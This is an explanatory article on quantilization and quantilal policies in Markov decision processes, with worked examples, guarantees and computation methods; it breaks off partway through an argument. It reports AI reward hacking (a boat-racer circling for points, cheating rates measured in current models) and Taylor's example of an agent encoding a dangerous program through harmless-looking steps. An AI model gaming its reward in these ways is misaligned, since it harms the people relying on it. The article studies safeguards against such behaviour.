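# Computing quantilizer-style robust policies in multi-agent Markov decision processes

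## Background: quantilizers and Markov decision processes

Quantilization is a method for choosing actions when an agent's stated goal may be partly wrong. A quantilizer draws at random from the high-scoring part of a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human operator might take in the same situation, whereas a maximiser takes the single highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the method for single decisions in 2015. In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy extended it to Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts over a series of steps, by treating the choice of behaviour as a game against an adversary.

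Quantilization addresses a problem with maximising a stated reward. A designer writes or trains a reward function with ordinary behaviour in mind, and it usually tracks what the designer wants over that behaviour, but it may stop doing so when a policy is trained to maximise it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. In normal driving, faster traffic goes with shorter journeys, so average speed is a sensible stand-in for short commutes. When the cars were trained to maximise average speed alone, the correlation broke down and commutes were longer than under the ordinary driving model. Maximising a stand-in reward failed in the same way in the paper's simulations of pandemic policy and blood-glucose control.

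Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, lists older examples, including a boat-racing program that circled in one spot to keep collecting the same boost and simulated walkers that evolved long legs and fell over, which counted as speed. Current AI systems still do it, and Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds no remedy that keeps working as capabilities grow. In tests by the safety company Gray Swan, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

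Errors in the reward do damage when they affect the behaviour that optimisation favours, and strong optimisation tends to favour rare behaviour, on which nobody checked the reward. Even a large error is harmless if it raises the reward by the same constant everywhere, because the reward still ranks all actions correctly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. In the formal version of this point in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable maximiser of an imperfect reward causes a catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. With only modest information, some imperfect reward can still improve on the status quo if the agent optimises it weakly enough, and quantilization is one exact way to do that.

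### Taylor's quantilizer

Let D be the reference distribution, which gives the probability of each action under the trusted behaviour, and let U be the stated utility. For a number q with 0 < q ≤ 1, a q-quantilizer ranks the actions from best to worst by U and keeps the top portion of the list, down to the point where the total probability under D reaches q. It then draws an action from this portion in proportion to D. An action a wholly inside the portion has probability D(a)/q, the action on the boundary has the remaining probability, and every action below it has none. With q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the reference. As q shrinks towards 0 it approaches a maximiser restricted to actions that the reference sometimes takes.

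A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the rule at work. A text generator has three possible outputs:

| Output | Reference probability | Stated reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The stated reward ranks the two common outputs correctly. The rare third output has the lowest quality but the highest stated reward, so a maximiser always produces it.

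Now take q = 0.1. The top tenth of the reference distribution consists of the third output, with its full 0.02, and 0.08 of the first. Dividing by 0.1 gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Define the hidden cost of an output as the amount by which its stated reward exceeds its true quality, or zero where there is no excess. Only the third output then has a hidden cost, of 0.24. Direct calculation gives the following averages, with a quantilizer at q = 0.51 for comparison:

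| Strategy | Stated reward | Maximum ratio to the reference | Hidden cost | Stated reward minus hidden cost | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (q = 1) | 0.552 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.547 | 0.743 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.51 | 0.621 | 1.96 | 0.009 | 0.611 | 0.880 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.624 | 10 | 0.048 | 0.576 | 0.800 |
| Maximiser | 0.640 | 50 | 0.240 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The maximum ratio is the largest factor by which a strategy makes any action more likely than the reference does. Taylor's three results concern this number, and Carey restates them with short proofs.

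*The expected hidden cost of a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of the reference.* This holds for every non-negative cost function, including ones nobody has thought of. The quantilizer chooses each action a with probability at most D(a)/q. Multiplying this inequality by the cost of each action and summing over all actions gives the bound. In the example, the quantilizer's expected cost of 0.048 equals the bound, which is ten times the reference's unrounded cost of 0.0048.

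*No strategy with the same maximum ratio has a better cost guarantee.* Suppose a strategy makes some action t times as likely as the reference does. If that action carries the whole hidden cost, the strategy's expected cost is t times the reference's. If the reference never takes the action, the cost has no upper limit. This rules out some natural-looking compromises, such as maximising a weighted sum of stated utility and resemblance to the reference. *When to use quantilization* observes that such a rule still tends to choose one fixed action, so its maximum ratio can be very large.

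*Among strategies whose maximum ratio is at most 1/q, the quantilizer obtains the most stated utility.* The limit on the ratio caps each action's probability, and the probabilities must add up to 1. The quantilizer maximizes stated utility under these constraints by giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next, and so on until the total reaches 1.

Together, these results guarantee that if the reference has an expected hidden cost of k, a q-quantilizer's expected true utility is at least its expected stated utility minus k/q. A smaller q raises the stated utility but also increases the deduction. In the example, the best guarantee is at q = 0.51, where the quantilizer drops the second output and keeps the other two in their original proportions. Lowering q further to 0.1 gains 0.003 of stated reward but adds almost 0.04 of hidden cost. When the stated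 utility is nearly constant, departing from the reference gains little, and plain imitation has the best guarantee.

The results above depend on the hidden term being a cost. Carey examined what happens when the stated reward can also be too low. Suppose the true value of the first output is M below its stated reward, and that of the second output is M above. The two errors cancel under the reference, which produces both outputs equally often. The 0.1-quantilizer has dropped the second output, so its average error is −0.8M, and M can be arbitrarily large. When errors are unlimited in both directions, only exact imitation has any guarantee. When an action's true value can fall only a limited amount below its stated reward but can exceed it by any amount, either the maximiser or the imitator has a better guarantee than any quantilizer between them. The assumption that the hidden cost is non-negative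 carries over to Markov decision processes.

MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's work, describes two further limits. The bound is relative to the reference, so if trusted behaviour leads to disaster once in a thousand decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer may do so once in a hundred. When ordinary actions tend to go either very well or very badly, the quantilizer can also multiply the harm without keeping the benefit that balanced it.

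Quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated decisions. An agent that quantilizes at q = 0.1 three times in a row can make a particular sequence of actions 1,000 times as likely as the reference does, and the expected value of a hidden cost that depends on the whole sequence can grow by the same factor. One could treat the sequence as a single action and quantilize once. This restores the factor of 10, but that limit then covers all the steps together, which leaves the agent less room to depart from the reference at each one. A less restrictive approach needs some assumption about the form of the cost. The Markov decision process version assumes that hidden costs attach to the individual states an agent passes through and add up over time.

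### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward for each state. The agent takes an action at each step, and the probabilities of moving to each possible next state depend only on the current state and that action. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The designer trusts a reference policy, σ, and wants to limit departures from it.

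Later rewards count for less than earlier ones. With a discount factor λ below 1, step n has the weight (1 − λ)λⁿ, counting from step 0, and the weights add up to 1. For λ = 0.9 they are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. The discounted visit distribution Zπ records the share of this weighted time that an agent following π spends in each state:

Zπ(s) = (1 − λ) × [Pr(state 0 is s) + λ Pr(state 1 is s) + λ² Pr(state 2 is s) + …]

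The expected discounted reward of a policy is the sum of Zπ(s) × R(s) over all states s, where R(s) is the reward of state s. The policy affects this reward only through Zπ. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same construction for state-action pairs and call it the occupancy measure, its usual name in reinforcement learning.

Two states are enough for a worked case. A delivery robot starts in a corridor, next to a loading bay. Under the reference policy it enters the bay from the corridor with probability 0.1 at each step, and once in the bay it stays with probability 0.5. Its chance of being in the bay is 0 at the start, then 0.1, 0.14 and 0.156, rising towards one sixth. The weighted average of the whole series has a short formula. Let z be the share of time in the bay, p the probability of entering and r the probability of staying. After the first step, the robot is in the bay either because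 it has just come in or because it stayed, so

z = λ[p(1 − z) + rz], which gives z = λp / (1 − λr + λp).

With λ = 0.9, p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the share is 0.09/0.64, or about 0.141.

If both probabilities double, so that the robot enters with probability 0.2 and always stays, the share becomes 0.18/0.28, or about 0.643. No action has become more than twice as likely in any state, yet the robot spends 4.57 times as much of its discounted time in the bay. If the bay holds a danger that the stated reward omits, the expected harm also grows by a factor of 4.57. Limiting how much action probabilities can grow therefore doesn't limit visits by the same factor, and when harm is attached to states, the expected harm depends on visits. From here on, "maximum ratio" means the largest factor by which a policy raises any state's visit share above the reference. Its natural logarithm, here about 1.52,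 is the Rényi divergence of order infinity between the two visit distributions.

Taylor's recipe does not transfer directly to visit shares. It relies on being free to give the actions in a single decision any probabilities, whereas the transition probabilities of an MDP restrict which visit distributions are possible. For example, the robot starts in the corridor, so even if it heads straight for the bay and stays there, it spends only 0.9 of its discounted time inside. Filling the best states up to a cap, one after another, may therefore require a distribution that no policy can produce. Computing the best policy requires a different method, using tools from game theory and linear programming.

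### Zero-sum games and linear programs

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Suppose a contractor must choose between job A, worth 4, and job B, worth 3, while an opponent secretly attaches a fine of 2 to one of the jobs. Always taking A guarantees only 2, and always taking B guarantees only 1. Choosing by a fair coin toss guarantees an expected income of 2.5, whichever job is fined. The opponent can prevent the contractor from expecting more than 2.5 by fining job A with probability 0.75 and job B otherwise.

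These two strategies form an equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing its own strategy while the other's stays the same. In an ε-equilibrium, each player could still gain by changing, but by no more than ε. The value of the game is 2.5. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has such a value if both players may randomise (the minimax theorem). The highest expected payoff that one player can guarantee itself then equals the lowest to which the other can limit it.

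A linear program is the maximisation or minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints. The contractor's problem has this form. Let x be the probability of taking job A and v the guaranteed income. The task is to make v as large as possible subject to

- v ≤ 3 − x (the fine is on A)
- v ≤ 1 + 3x (the fine is on B)
- 0 ≤ x ≤ 1

and the solution is x = 0.5, v = 2.5. Known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. For MDPs this makes a great difference. With 50 states and two actions in each, there are more than a quadrillion policies that choose one fixed action per state, far too many to compare one by one. A linear program for the ordinary optimal policy needs only one constraint for each pair of state and action, 100 in all.

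### Two meanings of "multi-agent"

Kosoy's version of quantilization is a two-player game in a limited sense. A controller chooses the policy, and an adversary chooses the hidden penalty on states. The adversary is a device for calculating the worst case, and the guarantee does not require a real opponent. The published polynomial-time algorithm solves only this game.

"Multi-agent" more often means several controllers acting in one environment, each with its own policy and perhaps its own reward. A Markov game models this situation, with the next state depending on the actions of all the controllers. No single controller determines how often the environment enters a given state, so a limit on the visit distribution limits the controllers' joint behavior.

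## The quantilal policy as one side of a two-player game

In Kosoy's game the controller moves first and chooses a policy π. The adversary sees π and then chooses the hidden penalty P, a cost of zero or more for each state. The adversary has a budget: averaged over the states that the reference policy σ visits, the penalty may not exceed 1. The controller receives the discounted reward minus the penalty, with the penalty multiplied by a weight η that converts it into units of reward. The guarantee of a policy is what it earns under the worst penalty within the budget:

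guarantee of π = lowest value of Σ Zπ(s) × [R(s) − ηP(s)], over all P with P(s) ≥ 0 and Σ Zσ(s) × P(s) ≤ 1.

A policy is quantilal relative to σ if no other policy has a higher guarantee. That highest guarantee is the guaranteed value, QV.

The budget reflects how much the designer trusts σ. Suppose the stated reward is too high in some states, but the average excess under σ is at most η. Some penalty within the budget then equals the excess in every state, so a quantilal policy earns a true reward of at least QV. The designer doesn't need to know which states are overrated. QV is also at least the stated reward of σ minus η, because the controller can always choose σ.

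The adversary knows the action probabilities in π but fixes the penalty before the controller draws any action. Randomising can therefore help the controller, as it helped the contractor who faced a hidden fine.

### The worst penalty

The guarantee has a simple formula. Let M be the maximum ratio of π, so that Zπ(s) ≤ M × Zσ(s) in every state. Multiplying both sides by P(s) and adding up over the states gives

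Σ Zπ(s)P(s) ≤ M × Σ Zσ(s)P(s) ≤ M.

No penalty within the budget can cost the controller more than M on average. The adversary can reach M by spending everything on one state. Let s* be a state where the ratio equals M, and set P(s*) = 1/Zσ(s*) with no penalty elsewhere. The average penalty under σ is then exactly 1, and under π it is Zπ(s*)/Zσ(s*), which is M. So

guarantee of π = Σ Zπ(s)R(s) − η × (maximum ratio of π).

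By Kosoy's Proposition 1, a quantilal policy maximises stated reward minus η times its maximum ratio, so the calculation does not need to include the adversary.

If σ never visits a state, a penalty there uses none of the budget, so the adversary can make that penalty arbitrarily large. Any policy with a nonzero chance of entering the state then has no guarantee. A quantilal policy therefore stays within the states that σ visits, however high the stated reward is elsewhere.

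The formula also reduces the number of policies worth considering. In principle a policy could take the whole history into account, but the guarantee depends only on Zπ, and a policy that ignores history can produce the same Zπ. For each state s, let π′(a|s) be the share of the discounted time in s at which the original policy takes action a. The visit shares of both policies satisfy the same balance equation:

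share of t = (1 − λ) × Pr(start in t) + λ × Σ (share of s) × π′(a|s) × Pr(t follows s and a),

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a. For λ below 1 this equation has only one solution, so the two visit distributions are equal. Kosoy concludes that some quantilal policy is always stationary, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state. Ordinary optimal policies have this property too. They can also be deterministic, with one fixed action per state, whereas a quantilal policy usually has to randomise.

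### A worked example

In this example, an agent begins in a start state with reward 0 and chooses among actions a, b and c, which lead to states A, B and C with rewards of 2, 6 and 10 respectively. These three states are absorbing, so the agent never leaves them. The discount factor λ is 1/2, so the first step carries half of the total weight. Under any policy, the agent therefore spends half of its discounted time in the start state and divides the other half among A, B and C according to the policy's action probabilities. The reference policy takes a, b and c with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so the visit shares of the start state, A, B and C are 0.5, 0.35, 0.125 and 0.025. The penalty weight η is 0.5.

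| Policy (probabilities of a, b, c) | Stated reward | Maximum ratio | Weighted penalty at worst | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | 1.70 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| Always a | 1.00 | 1.43 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Always b | 3.00 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Always c | 5.00 | 20 | 10.00 | −5.00 |
| Quantilal (0, 5/6, 1/6) | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

We can find the quantilal policy by fixing a limit M on the ratio and maximizing the stated reward within it. The best policy for a given M raises b and c to M times their reference probabilities and leaves the rest to a, which gives a stated reward of 1 + 0.7M. This works until M reaches 10/3, where b and c together have probability 1. After that, c can gain probability only if b loses it, and the reward rises more slowly, as 3 + 0.1M. Each unit of M adds 0.5 to the weighted penalty, so the best limit is M = 10/3, and QV = 1 +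 7/3 − 5/3 = 5/3.

The same policy is quantilal for any η between 0.1 and 0.7. Always choosing c is best below that range, and imitating the reference is best above it. We could instead fix the limit on the ratio and maximise reward under it, which is close to how Taylor's quantilizer works. Both formulations trace the same trade-off between reward and worst-case harm.

All three deterministic policies have lower guarantees than the reference. Always choosing b comes closest, but the adversary can concentrate the whole penalty on B.

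In equilibrium, the adversary holds every policy to at most 5/3 by putting a penalty of 16/3 on B and 40/3 on C. This uses the whole budget, since 0.125 × 16/3 + 0.025 × 40/3 = 1. Subtracting half of the penalty leaves B and C each worth 10/3 and A still worth 2. The agent spends half of its time in one of these states, so it can earn at most half of 10/3, which is 5/3.

Unlike this penalty, the one in the proof of Proposition 1 falls on a single state. A penalty of 40 on C alone does the same damage to the quantilal policy, because B and C have the same ratio. But a controller who knew that the whole penalty was on C would switch to b and earn 3. To keep every policy from earning more than 5/3, the adversary has to divide the penalty between the two states.

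In this example, the quantilal policy is Taylor's quantilizer with q = 0.3, applied to the one decision that matters, where b and c make up the top 30% of the reference's actions. The resemblance is limited. If the controller could choose visit shares freely, it would spend five sixths of its time in B and the rest in C, for a guarantee of 10/3, but the fixed starting point rules this out, as it does for the delivery robot.

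Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, the quantilal policy also depends on where the process starts. Suppose half of all runs begin in C. The reference's share of time in C then rises from 0.025 to 0.5125. Always choosing c in the start state now raises that share only to 0.75, a ratio of 1.46, and becomes the quantilal policy, with a guarantee of 6.77. The decision is the same as before, but the reference now spends so much time in C that the budget limits the penalty there to less than 2.

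### Limits on visits and limits on actions

Quantilizing separately in each state would be a simpler safeguard, but it only prevents each action from becoming more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference. As the delivery robot showed, visits can grow faster than action probabilities, and over a long run the gap can become very large. For example, suppose there are six doors in a row. The reference opens each with probability 0.1 and otherwise turns off into a side room for good, so it reaches the room behind the last door once in a million runs. If opening doors ranks highest, an agent that quantilizes at q = 0.1 in each state opens them all, so it reaches the last room a million times as often as the reference. In general, the factor can reach (1/q)ⁿ after n steps. A policy with a maximum ratio of 10 reaches the last room at most once in 100,000 runs, and even with sixty doors it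 would reach the last room at most 10 times as often as the reference.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that limiting how far a policy's action probabilities depart from the reference policy's almost never guarantees a minimum true reward, but limiting how far its visit shares depart can. They measure departures by the chi-squared divergence, which is the ratio of the new policy's visit shares to the reference policy's, averaged under the new policy, minus 1. Kosoy's formula uses the largest ratio instead.

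Their simulation of insulin treatment shows how the problem arises. The stated reward penalizes insulin use, so the trained policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step. Its action probabilities remain close to the reference, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The reference policy's true reward is −72.6 thousand. The best policy obtained with a chi-squared limit on actions scored slightly worse, at −74.8 thousand. The same kind of limit gave −54.7 thousand when applied to visits to states and −47.6 thousand when applied to visits to state-action pairs.

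A chatbot trained on ratings of single replies avoids the problem because it makes one decision per prompt, so the two kinds of limit are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the limits to differ for agents trained over many turns of conversation or with tools.

A limit on state visits can also miss harmful actions. Suppose the agent in the worked example has a fourth action, d, which the reference never takes and which also leads to C, perhaps by disabling an alarm. The visit shares of the states are the same whether the agent reaches C by c or by d, so a quantilal policy may use d in place of c without weakening its guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover harm from the action itself because it assumes that penalties attach only to states.

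Recording the last action as part of the state fixes this. "In C after c" and "in C after d" become separate states, and a quantilal policy never takes d because the reference never visits "in C after d". If the same action can be harmless in one state and dangerous in another, the record must also include the state in which the agent took it. The enlarged model has at most one state for each combination of previous state, action and current state, so the number of states stays polynomial. The new limit is at least as strict as the old one, because the old ratio for a state is an average of the new ratios for the ways of arriving there.

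The state description also matters for delegation. An agent that only needs to do well enough might build a maximiser to do the job. MIRI points out that a quantilizer can avoid this if the reference policy rarely delegates to maximisers. In an MDP, this protection requires a state description that shows whether a maximiser is running. Otherwise, the limit on visits does not apply to delegation.

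### Harm that depends on a sequence

Kosoy's penalties add up over time, so it doesn't matter how unlikely a whole run would be under the reference. This gives the controller more room to improve on σ than a limit on whole runs would.

Taylor illustrates the difference with two rounds of a simple game. In each round, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, while the reference policy picks its numbers uniformly at random. An agent that quantilizes each round at q = 1/8 names numbers above 7/8 and earns 1.875 on average over the two rounds. Each pair of numbers it might produce is 64 times as likely as under the reference policy. An agent that treats the pair as a single action and quantilizes once, also at 1/8, draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. It earns 1.667 on average, but each pair it might produce is only 8 times as likely as under the reference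 policy.

The extra reward comes with eight times the potential harm if hidden costs can depend on the pair as a whole. If the cost of a pair is the sum of a cost for each number, the bound does not increase, because quantilizing each round separately multiplies each round's expected cost, and therefore the total, by at most 8.

This works because the two rounds are independent. When one decision affects which states come next, as with the doors, additive penalties also require a limit on visit shares.

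Additivity can fail badly. In another of Taylor's examples, an AI trader buys or sells one share every minute, and the reference does either with equal probability. A computer elsewhere records each decision as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million decisions, runs the record as a program. If the trader always makes the decision needed to spell out a particular dangerous program, each decision is only twice as likely as under the reference, but the full sequence is 2^1,000,000 times as likely. No single purchase or sale is harmful, so penalties on individual decisions can't account for the danger.

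Including the past decisions in the state would restore the guarantee, since the state "the record spells out this program" would have an almost zero visit share under the reference. But remembering the last k decisions takes 2ᵏ states, which is manageable for ten decisions but not for a million. The designer has to judge how many past decisions could matter, and the guarantee does not cover harm that depends on earlier ones.

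### The adversaries behind other penalties

Many methods in reinforcement learning maximise reward minus a measure of distance from a reference policy. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that these methods amount to a game against an adversary who alters the reward. The choice of distance measure determines which alterations the adversary may make, and so which errors in the reward the policy can withstand.

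The most common distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the reference's. Suppose the controller maximises stated reward minus κ times the KL divergence between visit distributions. The adversary may then lower each state's reward by an amount Δ (a negative Δ raises it), as long as the reference average of exp(Δ/κ) is at most 1. Because the exponential grows quickly, the adversary can lower rewards only a little in rare states. The largest possible reduction in a state with reference share z is κ × ln(1/z). For a share of one in a million, this is about 14κ, whereas Kosoy's adversary could subtract a million times η.

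In the worked example, the policy with the best reward minus KL divergence takes each action with probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(R/κ), where R is the reward of the state it leads to. For every finite κ, this policy has a lower guarantee against Kosoy's adversary than the reference policy's 1.20. The guarantee is 1.07 with κ = 10 and 0.75 with κ = 5. The exponential factor raises the probability of the rare action c by a larger factor than that of b, whereas the quantilal policy raises both by the same factor. This lowers the guarantee because the adversary puts the whole penalty on C.

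These KL-based policies are still best replies to their own adversary. A KL penalty is sensible if a designer has reason to think that errors in rare states are moderate. The maximum ratio suits a designer who knows only that average harm under the reference is small and must allow for almost all of it occurring in one rare state.

### When the stated reward can also be too low

Like Taylor's bound, the guarantee requires the hidden term to be a cost. Carey drops that requirement by treating the true reward as the stated reward plus a hidden reward, which may be positive or negative but must average at least −k under the demonstrated behaviour. The idea is that a teacher may leave things out of the stated reward if they demonstrate them instead. Carey's theorems concern a single choice among actions, but the calculations also work for visit shares. In the worked example, k is the penalty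 weight, 0.5.

Suppose the true reward can exceed the stated one by at most u in any state. The adversary can then add u everywhere except in the state with the highest ratio. This raises the reference's average, which allows a larger loss in the remaining state. For a policy with maximum ratio M, the guarantee falls by a further (M − 1) × u. Carey proves that some quantilizer still has the best guarantee, but it may be the one with q = 1, which is imitation.

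In the worked example, each unit of M up to M = 10/3 adds 0.7 to the stated reward and now adds 0.5 + u to the amount subtracted from it. Once u exceeds 0.2, any departure from the reference therefore lowers the guarantee, and imitation is the best policy. The stated rewards run up to 10, so an underestimate of 2% of that range, in states that nobody can identify in advance, removes the whole advantage of quantilizing.

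If the true reward can instead fall at most m below the stated reward in any state but can exceed it without limit, the best guarantee comes from either maximising or imitating, depending on m. Maximising, which means always choosing c, guarantees 5 − m and imitation guarantees 1.2, so maximising is better for m below 3.8 and imitation is better above. The policy that was quantilal under the original assumption guarantees only 3.33 − m. Like the maximiser, it gives up A completely, so the adversary can place a large hidden reward on A to balance losses everywhere else. Its guarantee is lower than the maximiser's because it earns less stated reward.

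The guarantees under each assumption are as follows:

| Difference between true and stated reward in a state | Reference | Policy (0, 5/6, 1/6) | Always c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above zero | 1.20 | 1.67 | −5.00 |
| At most 0.1 above | 1.20 | 1.43 | −6.90 |
| At most 1 above | 1.20 | −0.67 | −24.00 |
| At most 3 below, any amount above | 1.20 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| At most 5 below, any amount above | 1.20 | −1.67 | 0.00 |
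| Any amount above or below | 1.20 | none | none |

Which row applies depends on the task. A hidden term that is always a cost is plausible for a narrow job whose benefits the designer can measure and whose unmeasured side effects are mostly harmful. It is much less plausible for an agent with broad freedom to act, because ordinary human behaviour also has large benefits that nobody wrote into the reward, and a policy that departs from that behaviour may lose them.

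Imitation is the only option in the last row because huge errors in opposite directions can cancel under the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues allow errors in both directions and still obtain a guarantee for policies that depart from the reference, because their assumption prevents this cancellation. They suppose that the stated and true rewards have a correlation of r, greater than zero, over the states and actions that the reference visits. For a given spread of the true reward, this limits the average squared error, and squares cannot cancel. Their theorem is

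(gain in true reward)/σ₁ ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in stated reward)/σ₂ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

where the gains are relative to the reference, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the true and stated rewards under the reference, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the visit distributions. It applies to policies that stay within what the reference visits, and a version for states alone holds when rewards depend only on the state.

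For the policy (0, 5/6, 1/6), the gain in stated reward is 1.63, σ₂ is 2.35 and χ² is 1.17. The right-hand side is positive if r is at least 0.77. With a correlation that strong, the policy is certain to earn more true reward than the reference, even if the stated reward is too low in some states and too high in others.

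## Computing the guaranteed value

Computing QV from its definition would mean searching over infinitely many policies for the controller and, for each one, infinitely many penalties the adversary could choose in reply. A policy may use the whole history, so describing one could take infinitely many probabilities, even in an MDP with two states. Kosoy makes the calculation manageable by showing that simple policies are enough and then solving the game from the adversary's side as a linear program.

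### Simplifying the policies

Kosoy's Proposition A.2 shows that some policy has a guarantee of exactly QV. This needs proof because in some games a player can get arbitrarily close to a best payoff without reaching it. The proof uses compactness. A policy assigns action probabilities to every possible history, and the possible values of these probabilities form a closed and bounded set, so every infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy. The visit shares converge too, because changing the action probabilities after step n can alter a visit share by at most λⁿ.

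When a sequence of policies converges, the guarantee can jump upward in the limit but not downward. For example, suppose the reference policy never visits some state, and the policies in the sequence enter it with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each of them has a guarantee of minus infinity, but their limit never enters the state and may have a finite guarantee. Because downward jumps are impossible, any sequence of policies whose guarantees approach QV has a limit point that attains QV.

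Proposition 2 replaces any quantilal policy with one that depends only on the current state s and the step number n. The new policy's probability for each action is the original policy's average probability for that action over all histories that lead to s at step n, weighted by how likely they are. Both policies start from the same distribution over states. If their distributions agree at step n, they also agree at step n + 1, because the chance of moving from s to any other state depends only on the average action probabilities in s. By induction, the two policies have the same distribution over states at every step, so they have the same Zπ and the same guarantee. This argument works for any fixed weighting of the steps.

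The averaging changes which runs occur. Suppose a courier reaches a junction from the north or the south with equal probability, and turns left only after coming from the north. The averaged policy turns left half the time, whichever way the courier came. Every street gets as many visits as before, but half of the runs now follow routes that the courier never took. Kosoy's penalties attach to single states, so the expected penalty is the same under both policies.

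Proposition 3 removes the dependence on the step number, using the balance equation for visit shares given earlier. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) illustrates the same construction with a process that has one state and two actions, "continue" and "stop". With λ = 1/2, a policy that continues twice and then stops visits the state three times, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, which add up to 7/4. It continues on the first two visits, whose combined weight is 3/2, so the stationary policy continues with probability (3/2)/(7/4) = 6/7. The stationary policy's discounted visits add up to the same total, 1 + 3/7 + (3/7)² + … = 7/4. However, the original run always lasts three steps, while the stationary policy stops at once in one run out of seven and lasts seven steps on average. The paper also extends the result to infinite sets of states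 and actions, and to some processes without discounting.

This second simplification does need geometric discounting. Suppose instead that only the first three steps count, each for one third. A machine starts in state X and may stay there or move to Y, and from Y it always moves to Z. Staying once and then moving gives visit shares of 2/3 for X, 1/3 for Y and 0 for Z. No stationary policy reproduces these shares, because if the machine ever leaves X under such a policy, it sometimes leaves at the first opportunity and is then in Z at the third step.

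### Why the controller has to randomise

Ordinary MDPs allow a further simplification to deterministic policies, which take one fixed action in each state. Grand-Clément (2026) explains why in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The achievable visit shares of state-action pairs form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Expected reward is linear in these shares, so it reaches its maximum at some corner.

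For each state, a linear function gives the controller's payoff when the adversary puts the whole penalty there. The guarantee is the minimum of these functions, so it is not generally linear, and its highest point can lie between corners. In the worked example, with rewards of 2, 6 and 10 for the three destinations, the corners "always a", "always b" and "always c" have guarantees of 0.286, 1 and −5. Mixing b and c in proportions of 5/6 and 1/6 guarantees 5/3, whereas the weighted average of their separate guarantees is 0. The mixture does better because the adversary answers "always b" by spending its whole budget on B and "always c" by spending it all on C, and it cannot do both at once.

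Grand-Clément points out that randomising leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which may be hard to justify to doctors choosing treatments.

### Why the usual recursion fails

With stationary policies, the controller's problem has finitely many unknowns, but it is still awkward to solve directly because the objective is generally not concave in the action probabilities. Reaching a distant state requires several choices in a row, so expected reward contains products of action probabilities from different states. The standard guarantees of convex optimisation therefore do not apply.

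The usual method for MDPs uses the Bellman equation to calculate the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow. A natural adaptation, in which the adversary chooses the worst penalty separately in each state, gives the wrong answer when the reward errors in different states share a budget, as Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*. The adapted recursion calculates the value of a different game, in which the adversary may choose the largest possible error in every state at once.

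The worked example shows how large the mistake can be. The reference's visit shares are 0.5 for the start state and 0.35, 0.125 and 0.025 for A, B and C, so the largest penalties the budget allows, if only one state is penalized, are 2, 2.86, 8 and 40 respectively. If the adversary could impose all four at once, then with η = 0.5 the start state would be worth −1 and the destinations 0.57, 2 and −10. The recursion would return "always b" with a value of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, but the correct value is 5/3. "Always b" actually guarantees 1, which is less than the reference's 1.20.

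Gadot and colleagues study a game similar to Kosoy's, in which a norm limits the total amount by which the adversary can change rewards. If the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, the worst-case loss is proportional to the policy's largest visit share. If each state's change is weighted by the reference policy's visit share, Kosoy's maximum ratio replaces the largest visit share. They handle the limit on total change by improving a policy in small steps, which also works in large environments. Kosoy's method gives the exact value for an MDP small enough to write down.

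### Exchanging the order of play

In the definition of QV, the controller commits to a policy and the adversary replies. The calculation is much easier if the adversary commits to P first, because the controller then faces an ordinary MDP with reward R(s) − ηP(s) in state s, which standard methods solve.

Letting the controller move second gives a value of at least QV, because the controller can ignore what it has learned from the first move. To show that the two values are equal, Kosoy uses Maurice Sion's 1958 minimax theorem, which generalises von Neumann's. *Elementary Proof for Sion's Minimax Theorem* (Komiya, 1988) states the theorem's conditions and proves it without the fixed-point theorems that earlier proofs relied on. Both players must choose from convex sets, meaning that any mixture of two allowed choices is also allowed, but only one of the sets has to be compact. Linear payoffs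 satisfy the other conditions.

Penalties on states that the reference never visits have no upper limit, so compactness has to come from the controller's side.

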